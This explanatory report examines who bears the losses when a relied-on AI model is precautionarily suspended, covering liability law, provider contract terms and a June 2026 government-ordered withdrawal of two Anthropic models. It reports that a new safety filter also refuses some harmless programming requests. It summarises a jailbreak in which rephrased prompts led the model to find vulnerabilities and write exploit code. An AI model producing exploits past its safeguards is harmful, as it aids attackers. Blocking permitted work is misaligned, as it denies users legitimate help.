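# Who bears the losses when a relied-on AI system is suspended as a precaution

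## What is lost when an AI system is suspended, and by whom?

A precautionary suspension means taking an AI system out of service because it may be dangerous, before anyone has established that it is. People and businesses that rely on the system begin to lose money, time or things harder to value in money as soon as it stops, whether or not the danger was real. Who bears those losses depends on contracts, insurance, accident law and the willingness of governments to pay. How the losses are divided may affect safety as well as fairness, since a company that expects a large bill for switching a system off has a reason to delay doing so.

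The developer is the company that builds the AI model and usually runs it for others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A deployer is an organisation that uses the AI system in its own work or builds a product on it, such as a bank with an automated help desk or a start-up that sells a legal research tool. A user is a person or firm that relies on the developer's or deployer's service without controlling the system. Most deployers reach the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. Developers can suspend a model only because they control this access. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, that restrictions are largely unenforceable once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

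### Outages, retirements and bans

An outage looks much like a suspension to the customer, but nobody chose it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in the running of large language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. It lists lost revenue, extra support work and damage to reputation as consequences, and a suspension brings all of these too. Engineers end an outage by getting the same system running again, but a suspension lasts until someone decides that the system is safe enough to return. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. So on the first day of a suspension, the developer often cannot tell its customers how long they will be without the system.

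Deployers know the date of a planned retirement in advance. In its public schedule, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic commits to giving at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it recommends a replacement. OpenAI gave less notice, about two weeks, before it retired its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). With either notice period, the deployer can test the replacement while the old model still works. A sudden suspension takes that time away, and much of the deployer's extra cost comes from rushing work it could have done before a planned retirement.

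A business whose AI supplier is suspended has to guess whether to keep staff idle or pay to move to another model that it may not need in a fortnight. A permanent ban removes that uncertainty. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, as the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A business built on such a system has to write it off.

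O'Brien and colleagues describe milder options than full suspension, such as blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests, removing a feature, or forbidding high-stakes uses. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a developer lowers the request limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. They expect full suspension to break more of deployers' products and send more deployers to competitors than these milder measures would.

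### Who can start a suspension

The developer can cut off access. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because of fabrication. Neither had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many other products.

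A deployer can stop using an AI system without stopping anyone else's use, and in the EU it will sometimes have to. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a "high-risk" system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the date the high-risk rules begin to apply to one large group of these systems, those listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

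Governments have also stopped AI services, mostly with powers made for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, including Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable for 19 days. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. He found no AI-specific US instrument that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

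### What each party loses

The developer loses revenue while the model is off, and perhaps afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues expect some customers to move to a rival during a long stoppage and the developer's reputation to suffer when the withdrawal breaks customers' products. They also see a legal risk for any developer whose contracts do not clearly reserve the right to withdraw a model.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides a little evidence on whether customers come back after a suspension. It followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and combine code. Before the suspension, 82.3% of their proposed code changes named Fable 5 as the model that had helped, compared with 26.9% in the two weeks after it returned. This fall probably overstates the damage, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days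 before the suspension and Hua selected people who had tried it in those days, when curiosity was probably highest. Anthropic may still have kept them as customers, since 74.6% of their labelled changes during the suspension named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. But the labels cover only Anthropic's models, so these shares cannot show how much work went to a competitor.

Deployers lose the margin on whatever they can no longer sell, but they save the fees they would have paid for the model. They may also have to rewrite instructions, test a substitute and have people do work that had been automated. These switching costs can arise even if the suspension is short. A deployer that has guaranteed its customers a working product may also owe them refunds, even though the failure began at another company.

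Users lose the service. For a firm, this may mean wasted staff hours or missed orders. In medicine or critical infrastructure, it may mean physical harm. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a shutdown in some industries could lead to deaths, so they want safety-critical customers to have a backup ready and to hear about a shutdown first.

Some losses are not financial. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it after protests and finally retired it the following February, users posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu analysed 61,846 of their public posts and found people defending a relationship built up over long use and disputing that the newer model replaced what they had. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) records users describing the removal as a bereavement; one wrote of being "in full grief mode". This work cannot show how common such attachment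 is, because people who post under a protest hashtag are not a random sample, but it does show that a refund would not make up for most of what some users lost.

A temporary suspension could be harder on these people than a definite ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online AI-companion communities, found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while users who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

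### Why losses stay where they fall

By default in accident law, a loss stays with whoever suffers it. Moving it to someone else costs money and leaves society no richer, so the person who wants it moved has to give a reason. That reason may be, for example, a contract that promises a refund, a statute that creates a right to compensation, or an insurance policy that covers lost income. Without such a reason, a deployer that loses $380,000 because its model was suspended bears the whole loss.

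In other settings, courts accept a defendant's carelessness as a reason to make the defendant pay for a loss. That reason is much weaker here because almost everything lost in a suspension is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In *The notion of pure economic loss and its setting*, a comparison of European legal systems, Bussani and Palmer write that it "strikes the victim's wallet and nothing else".

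A deployer that loses its API connection is in the position of a factory left idle by a power cut. Suppose a contractor carelessly cuts a power cable. In one factory, the metal in the furnace hardens and is ruined. The factory next door stands idle for a day. The owner of the ruined metal has suffered property damage, and the profit lost on that metal is consequential loss, which is recoverable in principle in every European system that Bussani and Palmer compared. The idle factory has suffered pure economic loss. Under the usual rule in Germany and the common-law countries, it recovers nothing from a merely negligent contractor, even if its loss is larger.

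The rule belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, so it does not stop a deployer from enforcing the developer's promises to it. French law makes little use of the distinction between pure economic loss and other loss. All the legal systems compared also allow recovery for pure economic loss that someone inflicts intentionally, where the conduct is culpable, immoral or contrary to public policy. Switching off a model is deliberate, but a developer that does it in good faith to prevent harm does not fit that exception well.

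Bussani and Palmer call the line between pure and consequential loss highly technical and perhaps artificial, since people's economic affairs are so entangled that damage to one person foreseeably reaches others. Under this distinction, a child who loses the support of an injured parent has suffered a pure loss, not a consequential one. The same entanglement makes AI suspensions expensive, because hundreds of businesses may depend on one model, each with customers of its own.

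### Mistaken and late suspensions

Anyone who can stop a system can err by failing to stop it when necessary or by stopping it without cause. Perez illustrates both errors with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the button; he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure people who are riding safely.

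A suspension is late if it comes after harm it could have prevented, and mistaken if later evidence shows it was not needed. Calling a suspension mistaken does not imply blame, since a developer may act sensibly on alarming evidence and learn days later that the alarm was false. Sometimes nobody learns whether a suspension was needed, because nobody can observe what the system would have done if it had stayed on.

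Reducing mistaken suspensions tends to increase late ones. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a threshold set too low will cause models to be pulled unnecessarily, which hurts both users and the developer, while one set too high could allow a catastrophe. The losses from a mistaken suspension fall on the developer, its deployers and their users, but the victims of a late one may include people who have never used the system. Whoever decides has to weigh the harm a suspension might prevent against the losses it will certainly cause.

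Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that no one stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. This suggests that stopping too little is common, though in some of those cases no one could have stopped the system. These data can't be used to estimate how common mistaken suspensions are, because a collection of harms leaves out systems that were suspended needlessly and would have hurt nobody.

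### A 19-day example

In a hypothetical case, a developer suspends a model for 19 days and loses $2 million a day. Its 500 deployers together lose $10 million a day, after subtracting the fees they save, and users lose $3 million a day. Without that subtraction, the fees would count twice, in the deployers' lost sales and in the developer's lost revenue.

| Bearer | Loss per day | Loss over 19 days | Share of total |
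|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer | $2 million | $38 million | 13.3% |
| Deployers | $10 million | $190 million | 66.7% |
| Users | $3 million | $57 million | 20.0% |
| Total | $15 million | $285 million | 100% |

The average deployer loses $20,000 a day, or $380,000 in total. Parties other than the developer bear about 87% of all losses. These are the losses before refunds, insurance payments or lawsuits redistribute them, and they are the same whether the suspension averted a disaster or was a mistake.

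Now suppose that the deployers can switch at once to a fallback model that does 70% of the work. If their losses shrink in proportion, they lose $3 million a day instead of $10 million, and $57 million over the 19 days instead of $190 million. With the other figures unchanged, the total drops to $152 million, of which the developer bears 25% and the deployers and users 37.5% each. (In practice users would gain from the fallback too. The developer would as well, if the fallback were another of its own models.)

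The $57 million estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the fallback costs as much per unit of work as the original and that switching is instant and free. If deployers need three days to switch, they lose $10 million on each of those days and $3 million on each of the other 16, for a total of $78 million. The losses may also be very uneven. If 350 of the deployers can use the fallback with no loss and the other 150 have products that do not work on it, the total is still $3 million a day, but each of those 150 firms loses its full $20,000 a day, as if no fallback existed.

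For programming, 70% may be too low. Hua compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Having Fable 5 raised the share of proposed changes accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, even though Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test. The acceptance rate is an imperfect measure, however, because more than nine in ten changes were accepted anyway, and in a sample of them nearly all the acceptances came from the programmers who had written the code.

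Evidence from the Italian ban is mixed. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana, Gurbaxani and colleagues, 2025) found that the productivity of Italian open-source programmers fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was unavailable, then returned to its earlier level. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reports that Italian programmers complained of disruption, but notes that other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, remained available. According to Hua, the study found no overall change in the output of experienced programmers.

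All these people could turn to another tool, and most could judge for themselves whether it was good enough. A deployer that has spent a year fitting a product around one model would find it harder to switch. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, too short a time for many businesses to have come to depend on it.

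## Who paid when two Anthropic models were withdrawn in June 2026?

The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, along with its sister model Claude Mythos 5, is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical case above. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Most losses stayed with whoever first suffered them. Anthropic reportedly offered some recent subscribers a partial refund. One business customer sued the government but seems to have asked only for the model's return.

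### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

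On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Tech Jacks Solutions, in *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), cites a New York Times report that officials first contacted the company at about 1:15 pm and gave it roughly 90 minutes. On either account, customers had no chance to prepare.

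Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it could not apply the order to foreigners alone and switched both models off for everyone. American customers therefore lost a service the order still allowed them to use. If an American customer asked the government for compensation, the government could reply that it had never told Anthropic to cut that customer off.

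The models came back in stages. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who bought it through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds were promised only that access would follow as quickly as possible.

Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, tell it quickly about serious ways around their safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continues work the company was already doing, but the new commitments are a burden from the episode that will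 last much longer than 19 days.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The Commerce Department did not publicly explain its concern. The closest thing to a government account came from David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. On 13 June he said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) and that the problem was "easily resolved". The forecasting company FutureSearch quotes him in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

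Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found the jailbreak. Their prompting got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026), relying on other media reports, says the researchers only had to rephrase a question and that Amazon took the finding to the White House.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. On the day of the order, it said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested this and found that three other models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

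If those tests are right, the suspension denied attackers very little, since they could have used Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this result. It says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after its June changes. But strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing, so this doesn't settle whether the order was justified.

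The repair fits parts of both accounts. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This supports Sacks's claim that the problem was easy to fix, but it isn't evidence that the company had refused to fix it. The new filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to Opus 4.8, so customers got back a slightly less useful product than they had lost.

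### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic lost the sales of Fable 5 and gained whatever those customers spent on its other models in the meantime. FutureSearch gives the launch price as $50 per million output tokens (small chunks of text the model writes), twice the $25 price of Anthropic's Opus models. A deployer that had planned to buy a billion Fable 5 output tokens over the 19 days would have paid Anthropic $50,000. If it bought the same number of Opus 4.8 tokens instead, it paid $25,000.

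In this example, Anthropic loses $25,000 of revenue, though it may save something on computing. The deployer keeps $25,000 but has to use a weaker model. If the deployer goes to a competitor, Anthropic loses the whole $50,000. So a developer with a good second-best model loses less than one with a single product.

FutureSearch tried to estimate the longer-term damage by updating its financial forecast for Anthropic on 18 June, six days into the suspension. The table gives its central estimates and the ranges it thought had an 80% chance of containing the true values.

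| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual recurring revenue, May 2027 | $93 billion ($58–145 billion) | $93 billion ($58–149 billion) |
| Market value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion ($0.75–1.60 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($0.63–1.84 trillion) |
| Date of stock-market listing | 20 December 2026 (September 2026 – May 2027) | 15 December 2026 (September 2026 – April 2028) |
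| Chance of listing before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |

The order made the bad outcomes in FutureSearch's forecast worse and more likely. The low end of the valuation range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and a long delay to the listing became more likely. FutureSearch also raised the probability of its most pessimistic scenario, in which conflict with the federal government becomes permanent, from 10% to 22%. Expected revenue did not change, and FutureSearch attributes the rise in the central valuation to the high price investors had just paid for SpaceX shares, not to the order.

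FutureSearch's unchanged revenue figure for May 2027 leaves out any sales Anthropic lost in June 2026, because annual recurring revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a year. FutureSearch was predicting that customers would still be there a year later. A company could lose $500 million during a suspension and show no change on this measure.

When FutureSearch reran its forecast after the controls ended, the low end of the valuation rose to about $720 billion, regaining roughly three-quarters of the loss. The feared delay did not happen. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, about four weeks before FutureSearch's most likely date in December. These forecasts come from a single source, which had been too pessimistic about the length of the suspension. On 18 June, its central estimate for the return of Fable 5 was 22 July, three weeks later than the actual date.

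FutureSearch expected some of the damage to remain, because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice. It expected Anthropic to have to list that risk in its prospectus even after the controls ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between the company and the administration a fragile truce.

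Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. People who buy the shares take on part of the cost of any future suspension. On the cover page, Anthropic warns them that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives its directors more freedom to accept the cost of switching a model off, although the government made that decision in June.

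Some costs would take years to appear in anyone's accounts. Fortune suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to models built in their own countries. A customer in Canada or Germany had just learned that the US government could cut it off in an afternoon because of its nationality, and it would face the same risk with any American developer.

### Refunds for subscribers

Tech Jacks Solutions, citing a Forbes report, wrote that Anthropic offered prorated refunds to people who had upgraded to a Pro, Max or Team plan between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* gives almost the same terms, requiring an upgrade after 9 June and cancellation before 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions had not confirmed the dates on any official Anthropic page, so the exact limits are a little uncertain.

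The refunds were small. Someone who upgraded to a $20 monthly plan on 10 June and cancelled five days later would get back $16.67, if "prorated" means payment for the 25 unused days. To get the refund, subscribers had to give up the whole plan, including the Anthropic models that still worked. The offer therefore let people undo a purchase they had made for Fable 5, but it paid nothing for lost work and nothing to people who kept their plans.

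Subscribers who had joined before 9 June apparently did not qualify. This makes some sense, since they had signed up before Fable 5 existed and still had everything they originally paid for. Deployers who paid by the token had no unused fee to recover. Larger firms with their own contracts depended on the terms they had negotiated, and Tech Jacks Solutions says standard service agreements almost never cover a government-ordered suspension.

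The offer added little for some Europeans, because Anthropic's ordinary refund rules already allow customers in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom to get a prorated refund within 14 days of purchase. A person in Paris who upgraded on 9 June would have had until 23 June, three days after the special deadline.

Anthropic was more generous with access than with cash. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it at no extra cost. Anthropic first set the offer to end on 7 July, which TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted was a shorter period than originally offered. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* records that the company then extended the offer to 19 July, so that it lasted 19 days, as long as the suspension.

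After that, Pro and standard Team users had to pay for Fable 5 by usage, though eligible users received a one-time credit. The free period partly made up for the lost days, but it was poorly targeted as compensation. Someone who never noticed the suspension got the same access as someone who lost a week's work, and Anthropic had already promised part of the free use at launch.

### The Legion lawsuit

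Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Its platform depends on Anthropic's models, and its programmers include Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, 11 days into the suspension, the company sued the federal government in Washington, DC. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company could never regain the competitive position it lost during a suspension.

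Legion sued the US government rather than Anthropic, though it said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under two statutes that allow it to restrict exports and foreign transactions, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) sets out these grounds.

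Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to block its enforcement during the case. Mealey's, in *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026), reports that Legion sought access to prevent the destruction of its business. Neither Mealey's nor The Next Web mentions a claim for money, which is unsurprising because the Administrative Procedure Act allows people to challenge an agency's action but not to collect damages for it. Even a quick victory would not have compensated Legion for the days it had already lost.

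Some of Legion's claims are doubtful. It called Fable 5 integral to building and operating its platform, but the model had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it. The platform must have run on something else before 9 June, and Legion's Canadian programmers could still use Anthropic's older models. Legion's rivals had lost Fable 5 too, so it is unclear which competitors Legion was losing ground to. Hua found that Fable 5 made little difference to how often programmers' changes were accepted, which is further evidence that a software team could work without it.

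Legion may still have suffered a loss. If it had spent those three days rebuilding part of its product around the new model, or had promised customers features that only Fable 5 could provide, going back to an older model would have wasted that work or broken those promises. A small company can also run out of money during an interruption too short to do a large one much harm. But Legion would have had to prove any such loss with its own accounts.

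The government lifted the controls seven days after Legion filed suit, which left little for a court to restore. It is unclear how the suit formally ended. A suit like this helps a business that has lost access to a model mainly when the suspension lasts longer than the court takes to act.

### Why the losses were limited

Customers of Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which had been the company's best widely available model until three days earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool and fastest-growing product, ran on models that the order did not affect. During the suspension, FutureSearch raised its forecast for Claude Code's annual revenue from $20 billion to $21 billion because more businesses were adopting the tool.

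It also helped that Fable 5 had been available only briefly. Most deployers could go back to whatever they had been using on 8 June, with instructions and tests they already knew worked. Those who had moved quickly to Fable 5 were worse off. Tech Jacks Solutions mentions teams that had built their work around the model's ability to take in a million tokens at once and now had to use models that might not match it.

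Some losses had little to do with sales. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lost access to the two models while evaluating them. This interrupted work that might have shown how large the risk was that the suspension was meant to reduce. The Next Web counts the institute among the allied users that the order cut off.

We can infer little from this about suspending a system that people have relied on for years. If an order had stopped all of Anthropic's models, customers could not have fallen back on Opus 4.8. At the $93 billion annual sales rate that FutureSearch forecasts for May 2027, 19 days without any sales would cost Anthropic about $4.8 billion. Its customers would also have losses, probably including the long and expensive work of moving established products to another company's model.

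Anthropic's own defence also shows that the fallback was fragile. Anthropic argued that competing models could do everything the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. If that is right, a government that treated every developer alike would have had to suspend GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as well. The losses were small partly because the government acted against one new model and not against others that could do the same thing.

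### The supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the government since the winter because it refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth also designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems.

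This differed from an ordinary precautionary suspension. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

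The financial harm was larger and better documented than in June. One business partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and might have to redesign products they sold to the government. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that figure.

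Judge Lin's ruling brought Anthropic no money. She declared the measures unlawful, cancelled them, and ordered that they not be repeated, which is what the company had asked for. She had already blocked them temporarily on 26 March, which prevented most of the feared loss. Anthropic and its customers still had to bear whatever they had lost in the 27 days before that.

The victory was also incomplete, because Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a different statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that one in another court. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing what was at stake for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A divided panel of the court upheld the designation on 25 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's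 entry on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

The designation is a better guide than the June order to what happens when an organisation has to give up a model it has long used. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Department of War called Anthropic a threat to national security and barred its contractors from using Claude, but required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months while the department replaced it. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 without notice.

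## What can customers recover under their contracts with AI providers?

Under AI providers' standard business terms, a deployer that loses access to a model can usually recover a small credit or nothing. Providers promise little about availability, reserve broad rights to suspend access, and exclude liability for lost profits, which make up most of a deployer's losses.

### What providers promise

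A service credit is a discount on future bills that a provider owes when its service falls below a promised level. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) provides such credits to customers of Bedrock, the service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers. AWS promises to make reasonable efforts to keep Bedrock available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The customer gets a credit of 10% of the month's charges if availability falls below 99.9%, 25% if it falls below 99%, and 100% if it falls below 95%.

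Customers who buy directly from a developer may get no such scheme. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer its models "as is" and "as available", with no uptime promise. OpenAI's general services agreement of May 2025 has no uptime promise either, but it does warrant that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to online terms, reports in *OpenAI Business Terms* that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, and that it has the same three grounds for suspension and the same 12-month liability cap and still excludes indirect losses.

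| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime promise | None | None in the general agreement | 99.9% a month |
| Credit scale | None | None in the general agreement | 10%, 25% or 100% of the month's charges |
| Credit is the sole remedy | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, unless the main AWS agreement provides otherwise |
| Main exclusions | Losses from a permitted suspension; events beyond its control | Beta services; problems caused by other companies' services | Events beyond AWS's control; suspension under the main agreement; inoperable models |
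| Grounds for suspension | Risk to the services; customer's violation; legal prohibition; materially higher cost; loss of a supplier | Legal requirement; customer's violation; security emergency | Left to the main AWS agreement |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, no minimum period | Reasonable efforts, or none if necessary | Left to the main AWS agreement |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | For downtime, the credit |
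| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | For downtime, nothing beyond the credit |

Other large cloud companies probably offer terms similar to Amazon's. Compute Law Blog's *Cloud and hosting agreements and SLAs for AI workloads* reports that they usually promise 99% to 99.95% uptime for AI, with credits as the only remedy. It adds that Microsoft Azure's agreement for OpenAI models covers uptime but not the speed or quality of the answers. This is a blog's summary, which is weaker evidence than the agreements.

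OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* instead use "service credits" to mean usage that a customer has paid for in advance. OpenAI can suspend these credits along with the customer's account.

### How a claim fails

Suppose a deployer asks Anthropic for the $380,000 it lost in a 19-day suspension. The deployer must first identify a promise that Anthropic broke, which is difficult because Anthropic expressly declines to promise uninterrupted service. Anthropic can then rely on its right to suspend service, for example if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, or if serving the customer would materially raise its costs. Where a ground for suspension applies, Anthropic accepts no liability for any resulting loss.

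These grounds fit a government order better than a developer's own precaution. If Anthropic withdrew a model after discovering that it was helping criminals write malware, no law would have required the withdrawal and most customers would have done nothing wrong. Anthropic would have to argue that there was "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", which sounds more like a threat to its own computers than a danger to the public. It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI's security-emergency clause would apply, because OpenAI promises to help restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, and a customer cannot resolve a problem with the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues warned of the legal risk that unclear clauses like these create.

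Even the June 2026 order does not fit these terms exactly. If the same terms applied then, an American company with only American staff could have argued that the law did not stop Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic might have replied that checking every customer's nationality would have materially raised its costs.

Winning that argument would gain the deployer little, because Anthropic also excludes lost profits, lost revenue and the cost of buying a substitute. The cap applies only to what is left after these exclusions. A deployer that has paid $120,000 a month for a year has a cap of $1.44 million, almost four times its loss, so the exclusion of lost profits bars its claim and the cap does not. The cap matters more to new customers, because a deployer that had paid for only three days, at $4,000 a day, could recover no more than $12,000.

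OpenAI does not list the cost of a substitute among the losses it excludes. A deployer that proved a breach might therefore recover the extra price of a rival's model as a direct loss.

The dispute procedure also discourages small claims. Anthropic's customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before taking it to a single arbitrator. The arbitration takes place in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. Customers also give up the right to join a class action, so deployers with the same complaint would each have to arbitrate separately.

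The law limits what liability a provider can exclude, but these limits seldom help customers recover losses from a suspension. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code stops a company from excluding liability for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 applies to caps on damages as well as to complete exclusions. It also held that companies may limit their liability for an ordinary breach of contract, and a suspension in good faith would rarely amount to more than that.

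### What a credit is worth

One deployer in the 19-day example loses $20,000 a day, or $380,000 in total, and normally pays its provider $120,000 a month. A 25% credit on a full month's bill would return $30,000, about 8% of that loss. If the contract excluded legally required suspensions, the deployer would receive nothing.

On Bedrock's scale, however, a 25% credit is for failures lasting between about 7 and 36 hours in a 30-day month, and nineteen days without service would earn 100%. If the deployer pays by use, its bill covers only the 11 days on which the service worked, so the credit is $44,000. If it pays a fixed price, the credit is $120,000, but its loss is also more than $20,000 a day, because that figure assumes that the deployer saves $4,000 a day in fees, and on a fixed price it saves nothing.

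| | Pays by use | Pays a fixed price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bill for the month | $44,000 | $120,000 |
| Loss with no credit | $380,000 | $456,000 |
| Loss after a 25% credit | $369,000 | $426,000 |
| Loss after a 100% credit | $336,000 | $336,000 |

So even a full credit leaves the deployer $336,000 worse off. The deployer must also keep buying from AWS to benefit, since the credit only reduces future bills. If ten of the 19 days fell in one month and nine in the next, both months would drop below 95%, and a customer on a fixed price would get $240,000 instead of $120,000.

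But a withdrawn model may not count as downtime. AWS measures availability using requests for models that are available on Bedrock, and it counts only errors with the internal server failure code. A request for a model that AWS has removed would probably produce a different code. If a government order caused the withdrawal, AWS could also argue that the cause was outside its control.

AWS treats any five-minute period without requests as fully available, so a deployer that sends its work to another provider earns no further credit. To get a credit, the customer must list every affected period (there are 5,472 in 19 days) and supply logs of the errors.

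### When the law prevents performance

A force majeure clause excuses a party that fails to perform because of events beyond its control. Anthropic's single-sentence version protects both sides. A government order to withdraw a model fits the clause well, but a developer's own decision to withdraw one fits poorly, because the developer could have left the model running.

A customer might also argue that the developer provoked an order by its own conduct. If Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, as David Sacks said it did, the June order was arguably within its control.

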